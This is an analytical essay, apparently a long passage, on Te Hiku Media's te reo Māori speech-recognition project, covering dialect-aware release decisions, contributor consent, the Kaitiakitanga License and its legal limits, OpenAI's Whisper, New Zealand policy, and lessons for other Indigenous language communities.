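Three or four engineers and two or three language specialists took part in deciding whether a model was ready. The engineers reviewed the error rates and the specialists read the transcripts, then they met to discuss the results. The specialists effectively have a veto, because the team has to keep working on a model if they don't think it is ready. The group asked whether a mistake would upset speakers of the language. They decided that confusing *ko* with *kua* would not, but that misspelling a word because the speaker had pronounced *wh* the northern way would.

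The team suspected that the problem came from the 930 hours of English it had added so that the model could handle both languages. To restore the balance, the engineers added more than 500 hours of synthetic data that switches between languages, along with the 90 hours of Kōrero Māori recordings. The error rate improved again, and the problem was fixed well enough for release. But the engineers added both kinds of data together, and Leoni and colleagues report no test without the extra English, so it is unclear whether the diagnosis was right or which data solved the problem.

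It is a good example of people overruling a metric, although the only account comes from the team itself. The choice was fairly easy in the end, since Te Hiku lost some time to the delay but the corrected model scored better anyway. It would have been harder if respecting a dialect had made the model permanently less accurate for everyone else.

### Who speaks for contributors from other iwi?

The recordings that helped rescue the northern dialect came from speakers all over New Zealand who belong to many iwi, but Te Hiku's trustees represent only five. Leoni and colleagues say the *wh* error was unacceptable because of Te Hiku's responsibility to those five. Other regions have their own pronunciations. Tūhoe people in the eastern Bay of Plenty, for example, often say *n* where others say *ng*. Leoni and colleagues don't say whether Te Hiku would have held back a model that got this wrong,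 and Tūhoe have no trustee to raise the issue.

The biggest gap between Te Hiku's practice and the Māori principles is in accountability. Under whanaungatanga, an organization that holds data is accountable to the communities, groups and individuals who supplied it, wherever they live. Te Hiku is formally accountable only within the Far North. Volunteers elsewhere must rely on the license, Te Hiku's reputation and whatever public pressure they can apply.

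Te reo is a taonga of the Māori people as a whole, so Te Hiku had no obvious body to hand the recordings to, and someone had to look after them. In its charter, Te Mana Raraunga offers its members' expertise where no Māori body has a mandate to govern a dataset. Te Hiku could also give speakers from other regions a formal say over the Kōrero Māori recordings without changing who owns the station.

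Under a partnership with Te Hiku, RNZ is releasing past radio recordings for language tools, in a project that also involves Ngā Taonga, the national sound and film archive. People who spoke on the radio decades ago can't have agreed to let their voices train speech recognition software. Te Mana Raraunga's principle of manaakitanga says that stronger governance must make up for less clearly defined consent. The agreement's ban on profit and its review of how the tools handle dialect are safeguards of this kind. They would be stronger if the speakers' families helped enforce them.

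### Consent and withdrawal

In 2018 contributors were told they would still own their audio. Under the license for Rongo, learners who choose to share recordings with Te Hiku Media make it the guardian of those recordings, the model's scores for them and the learners' progress in the app. The two statements are about different apps and don't strictly conflict, since a guardian need not be an owner. But most people would expect the owner of a recording to decide what happens to it, and with Rongo, Te Hiku decides, provided the use fits tikanga and helps te reo.

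Kaituhi's users, by contrast, remain guardians of what they upload. This is probably because broadcasters bring their own archives to Kaituhi, while Te Hiku asks Rongo's learners for recordings to train models and study pronunciation. Individual learners therefore give up more control than organizations do.

The initial consent is well designed. Rongo processes speech on the phone, and Te Hiku receives nothing unless the user decides to share it. Users can later delete all their data in the app's settings, though deletion may take up to 24 hours. Otherwise, Te Hiku keeps the data indefinitely.

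The policy doesn't cover models already trained on a recording. Deleting the file doesn't change the trained model, and the surest way to remove the recording's influence would be to retrain the model without it. One learner's voice makes very little difference to a model trained on thousands of hours of speech, so few people would notice its influence. But if Te Hiku can't undo this use, it should tell people before they share their recordings.

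Te Hiku indicates in the store listing for its Kōrero Māori app that it may collect recordings without linking them to the user's identity. This is good for privacy but fits less well with Te Mana Raraunga's principle of whakapapa, under which there should be a record of the parties involved in collecting data. It could also make one person's recordings hard to find if their family later wanted them back.

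Te Hiku can also change the terms. It calls the Kaitiakitanga License "a living license", and it can revise Rongo's privacy policy by posting a new version online. This flexibility is useful because nobody in 2018 could have listed every future use of a voice recording. But Te Hiku doesn't promise in either document to notify contributors of changes or tell them who has used their recordings.

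## Can the license protect Māori data, and can other communities do the same?

Te Hiku can keep its promises to contributors only if it can stop outsiders from misusing their recordings. Te Hiku's main legal tool for this is the Kaitiakitanga License, which works best against people who have signed it.

### What contracts and copyright can do

Anyone who wants to use the Papa Reo interface has to sign an agreement first, which makes the license a contract. If a company used the tools for surveillance, Te Hiku could sue it for breach. It could also cut off the company's access, which would be quicker and much cheaper than a lawsuit.

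But a contract binds only those who agree to it. A partner with access to the recordings could pass copies to another firm, which could then train a model on them. If Te Hiku found out, it could sue the partner, but it would have no contract with the other firm.

Copyright might apply to that firm even without a signed agreement. The owner of a recording can object when someone copies it without permission, though courts and governments still disagree about whether training a model on it infringes copyright. Copyright does not cover the words in the recording, the grammar or the northern pronunciation of *wh*, so a company could pay a fluent speaker to record something new and Te Hiku would have no claim. Copyright also eventually expires, even though the duties of a kaitiaki pass to the next generation.

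In *Data is a Taonga* (2023), Katharina Ruckstuhl of the University of Otago describes how intellectual property law applies to taramea, a mountain plant whose resin the iwi Ngāi Tahu traditionally made into a fragrance. A trademark covers the name of Mea, a present-day perfume based on it, and copyright covers the text of the perfume's website. But copyright in journal articles about the plant, including what they record of Māori knowledge, belongs to their authors, and nothing in the articles suggests that Ngāi Tahu still has an interest in it. Te reo is in much the same position. Particular recordings have owners, but neither copyright nor contract gives Māori as a people a claim to the language.

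The Waitangi Tribunal considered this problem in a claim Māori lodged in 1991. Twenty years later, it reported that guardianship and property are different ways of thinking about rights in valued things, and recommended changes to intellectual property law. Ruckstuhl writes that the government began to act only in 2019. In 2021 the Tribunal found that the Māori relationship to data is part of the Māori knowledge system, which is a taonga, and that the Crown had failed to protect Māori interests when it agreed to trade rules on cross-border data. The government then changed how it negotiates trade deals, and the Data and Statistics Act 2022 recognizes Māori interests in official data. These changes affect what officials do but give Te Hiku no new claim against a company overseas.

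In 2024, Kukutai noted that New Zealand still had no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act did not recognize collective privacy rights. Communities can attach digital labels explaining where cultural material came from and how to treat it, but nobody has to follow them. Kukutai concluded that the best defense "may well be Māori communities themselves".

A September 2024 headline from the news site Newsroom, listed among the sources of B2B News' *Treasury put Treaty obligations on the balance sheet*, put it more strongly: "Law can't protect world-leading te reo Māori AI database". This is too strong, since Te Hiku can sue a partner that breaks its agreement, but the law can't protect the larger claim that Māori should decide what others do with their language.

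### Whisper and the speech Te Hiku never controlled

In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model that works in dozens of languages. It had trained the model on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. According to Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*, 1,381 of those hours were in te reo. That is 0.2% of the total, but more than four times what Te Hiku collected in its recording competition.

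Te Hiku's staff replied on the Papa Reo website in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). They accepted that a single model for many languages was a breakthrough, but asked why its release had drawn so little criticism when artists were protesting loudly about image generators. In a blog entry titled *8th February 2023*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) picked out their main questions: where OpenAI got Indigenous data, who gave it access, and "who gave them the right to create a derived work from that data". OpenAI did not respond to Context's request for comment.

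The license would have been little help here. OpenAI had not signed it, so Te Hiku had no contract to enforce. To claim copyright infringement, Te Hiku would have to show that OpenAI copied Te Hiku's recordings, but OpenAI has not published the audio. Nobody outside the company can check whose voices are in it or how many of the 1,381 hours are really te reo. If the recordings came from other broadcasters or from people's own videos, Te Hiku has no claim. Even if Te Hiku had won in court, OpenAI could not have recalled the copies of the model that people had already downloaded.

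Te Hiku's objection is wider than copyright, though, and would apply even to a company that obeyed every copyright law. The Open University's *Cultural Case Study*, which teaches students about Māori data, presents the dispute as a matter of self-determination, under which foreign companies and states have no right to make decisions that affect Māori communities. Jones told Context that it is up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak their language, and that the communities the data came from should decide how others use it.

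Jones's rule that the community should decide is reasonable, but hard to apply to speech collected from the web. A teacher who posts lessons in te reo may be delighted if they are used to improve speech recognition on phones, but the teacher's iwi may not be. Someone would still have to work out which community should decide and who speaks for it.

Commercial models have since become much better at te reo. Pam (2026), in *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech’s Values*, reposts part of an IEEE Spectrum article reporting that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all write the standard form of the language fluently. In the article, Te Taka Keegan, a professor at the University of Waikato, complains that the companies "scraped all of that data with no input from us". Te Hiku's refusal to share has therefore kept particular voices out of commercial AI, above all those of elders whose dialects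 are much rarer online than the standard language, but it has not kept out te reo itself and probably never could have.

### What has the government proposed?

Officials have recognised the problem. In a July 2024 note quoted by B2B News, Treasury warned that generative AI "may cut across Māori data sovereignty" and said the Crown has a duty to protect taonga such as language. In a 2025 briefing, the Ministry for Culture and Heritage raised the option of new rules for cultural content made by AI.

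The government's AI strategy of July 2025 was more cautious. In *Addressing barriers to AI uptake in New Zealand*, the business ministry (MBIE) prefers to update existing legal frameworks when a need arises. Taiuru gave two rather different assessments of how the strategy treats Māori. In a comment for the Science Media Centre, he found tens of references to Māori, Māori data and tikanga in the documents, but no separate heading for the Treaty. In his slides, *AI and data governance*, he says the strategy mentions neither the Treaty nor Māori data sovereignty principles. Either way, the strategy created no new right that Te Hiku could use.

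Iwi leaders made a more detailed proposal that October through Te Kāhui Raraunga, a trust that handles data for their national forum. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025) reports that the framework asks public agencies to monitor AI systems for bias and make sure they can stop using any that turn out to be prejudiced. It also calls for an independent monitoring body and a public register of the algorithms that agencies use. These measures would be useful checks on the state, the original focus of the Māori data sovereignty movement, but they wouldn't have stopped Whisper, because no New Zealand agency built or bought it.

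In September 2026, the opposition Labour Party came closer to addressing Te Hiku's problem. Its *AI in New Zealand’s Interests Action Plan* (2026) promised to work with iwi and hapū (sub-tribes) on how Māori data is "collected, owned, governed and used". It also promised a framework for creators to control AI companies' use of their work and get paid for it. The framework could help Te Hiku as the owner of recordings, but a copyright scheme would still not cover the language itself. Labour has since lost its chance to carry out the plan, at least for now. MacManus (2026), in *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*, calculates that the left has no path to government, even with the support of Opportunity, a small party that holds the balance of power.

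### The case for open data

If the law can't keep te reo away from large companies, Te Hiku's restrictions may mostly affect people with less money. A student who wants to study northern vowels or build a te reo spelling aid has to ask for data that a wealthy company can replace by scraping the web or hiring speakers. The restrictions also make it harder for outsiders to check Te Hiku's accuracy figures. If Te Hiku shared the data openly, more people could find its mistakes and build tools it has no time to make.

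Mozilla's Common Voice is the obvious place to do this. When Hao wrote about it in 2022, anyone could download its recordings for any purpose. Te Hiku has refused to add its data. In his 2022 slides, Mahelona compares Common Voice to museums that took Indigenous artifacts in the eighteenth century and to national parks, for which governments took Indigenous land in the name of the public good. He also makes the license's argument against open access, that better-funded outsiders gain the most from it.

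Mahelona is surely right about who would gain most from open data, but a Māori student with a laptop might also be better off with it, even if Google gained more. Whether that is so depends on how Te Hiku handles requests for access. If it readily helps Māori researchers and small developers, the restrictions do little more than delay them.

Te Hiku is also more open than the museum comparison suggests. It has published code for collecting the Māori words in parliamentary debates and a list of words that Māori and English spell the same way. University researchers have built on both. With the speakers' permission, it could probably also release a small set of test recordings so that outsiders could measure the accuracy of its speech recognition without access to the archive.

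Other Indigenous communities have chosen Common Voice. The platform added eight Taiwanese Indigenous languages in February 2025, and local language teachers and other volunteers had already collected over 60 hours of speech, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla expands volunteer-led push for inclusive AI in Taiwanese Indigenous languages* (2025). That averages less than eight hours per language. A community with so little data, and no broadcaster to host it, may reasonably decide that a free platform is worth some loss of control.

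### Has anyone else used the license?

The New Zealand government's Service Innovation Lab, a team that redesigned public services, had adopted the license before Hao reported in April 2022 that no organization except Te Hiku had used it. The Lab asked Te Hiku's permission and made the license its default for content based on Māori knowledge. It planned to embed the terms in its images, reports and videos so that the terms would not get lost when people shared the files. According to the Service Innovation Lab's *Our Story*, the Lab operated from 2017 to mid-2020. dns.govt.nz's *Blog Posts* dates the announcement to December 2021, perhaps because someone updated it, but that is still before Hao's article. Hao may have meant organizations that wanted data for AI, which the Lab did not.

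The first clear case of AI data under the license came a few months later. In *The Development of a Labelled te reo Māori-English Bilingual Database*, James, Shields and colleagues (2022) labeled 66 million words of parliamentary debates as Māori or English. Software needs such examples to learn where a bilingual speaker switches languages. Simple rules handled most words, but some, such as *home* and *rite*, exist in both languages, and the labeling took six months. Only about 843,000 of the words were Māori.

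James and colleagues share their database of parliamentary debates on request, under the Kaitiakitanga License. But Jones and Mahelona of Te Hiku Media co-wrote the paper, so its use of the license is weak evidence that outsiders want it. Anyone can also collect the debates again from Parliament's website, so in practice the license protects only the labels and the months of work that went into them.

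The 2024 agreement with RNZ and Ngā Taonga is a more important case, although this time Te Hiku accepted conditions instead of setting them. RNZ had shared its archive with other media organizations but had never let anyone use it to develop AI tools. It signed an initial agreement with Te Hiku in December 2023. Ngā Taonga then consulted Māori, through an online meeting and direct conversations with people and iwi, before the three organizations settled the terms.

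RNZ and Te Hiku agreed to a ban on profit, limits on reuse and a review of how the tools handle dialect. They also agreed that Te Hiku would receive only unrestricted material that RNZ had already broadcast. The first batch came from a collection already open to the public, which kept the risk low. RNZ also planned to use the Papa Reo interface in its own work, so it would in turn have to accept Te Hiku's terms.

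All these partners are in New Zealand and dealt with Te Hiku directly. They wanted to treat Māori material properly, and they used the license or a similar agreement as a guide. The license has been more useful for guiding partners like these than for acting against companies that don't care.

### What would another community need?

Te Hiku started with advantages that few communities have. It had decades of recordings, and Māori make up about 17% of New Zealand's population, so it could find thousands of volunteers and a few data scientists. Hao also credits te reo's similarity to English, but that is only part of the explanation. James and colleagues point out that te reo spelling, unlike English spelling, matches its sounds almost one to one. Vowel length still causes trouble. Telkom University's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech’s Values* (2026), another repost of the IEEE Spectrum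 article, gives the example of *keke* (cake), *kēkē* (armpit) and *kekē* (to creak).

Papa Reo's seven-year government grant, from the Strategic Science Investment Fund, started in 2020 and is due to end around 2027. Te Hiku will then need to renew the grant or find other income. If it depended on income from its tools, it would lose money each time it turned away a customer on principle.

Te Hiku also depends on foreign technology. It bought its main computer at a 50% discount, and Lee reports that it builds its models with software and A100 chips from the American company NVIDIA. The software is open source, so NVIDIA can't easily take it back, and the chips Te Hiku owns will keep working. But Te Hiku will eventually have to buy new ones, and a community without a discount or a grant might not be able to afford its first computer.

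The Makah, on the Pacific coast of the United States, would find it far harder to copy Te Hiku's method because their language had only around a dozen speakers in 2022. Te Hiku's 310 hours of recordings came from about 2,500 people, an average of about seven minutes each. A dozen Makah speakers would have to record almost 26 hours each to match that, and some of them may be very old. Makah also uses a single long word where English would use a sentence, so methods designed for English may not work. Caroline Running Wolf, who was working on Makah speech recognition with her husband Michael, told Hao that before Te Hiku's success "we didn't even consider looking into it".

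Cook Islands Māori is a more encouraging case because the language is related to te reo. The researcher who started from Te Hiku's data needed only tens of hours of new speech for a first model. Te Hiku's archive could also help other Polynesian languages. Te Hiku's control of the archive is an advantage here because it can share the data with related communities without opening it to everyone. The smaller community becomes dependent on Te Hiku, but that may well suit it better than depending on OpenAI.

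Some projects need much less speech. Keegan and Kingsley Eng, then a master's student, built a synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect of te reo. It was in testing by September 2025, according to the University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025). AcademicJobs' *University of Waikato Leads Māori-Led Sovereign AI with Dialect Voice Innovation* says they used ten hours of recordings from one language expert. Ten hours can be enough because a synthetic voice has to sound like only one person, while a speech recognizer has to understand everyone.

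Keegan and Eng insisted that the people who speak the dialect must keep ownership of the voice and everything used to build it. Speakers of a dialect are not an organization that can sign a license, so some body will have to hold the voice for them. Te Hiku had solved this problem before it began recording, because five iwi already owned the station. Google funded the voice through a grant that AcademicJobs describes as unrestricted. If that description is right, a community can take a technology company's money without handing over its data.

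Another Māori group chose to build on a company's platform. It used about 10,000 written sentences and 500 spoken phrases to teach Microsoft's Azure AI to translate and speak the Nāti dialect, according to Microsoft's *How AI is helping Māori recover their own voices* (2024). The group doesn't have to buy and run its own computers, but it relies on Microsoft to keep the service available and affordable. The article is promotional, and it describes what the project's leader expected from a trial that hadn't finished.

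The law also differs between countries. Michael Running Wolf told Context that federally recognized tribes in the United States can restrict data collection on their reservations, whereas Te Hiku's license restricts only those who have signed it. But the tribes' power ends at the reservation's border, and companies have no legal duty to pay a tribe for its data or give it access to what they collect. Running Wolf suggested that Indigenous communities form a data cooperative, which could pay them for their data and speed up research. It might also let small peoples such as the Makah share engineers and computers that they could hardly afford alone.
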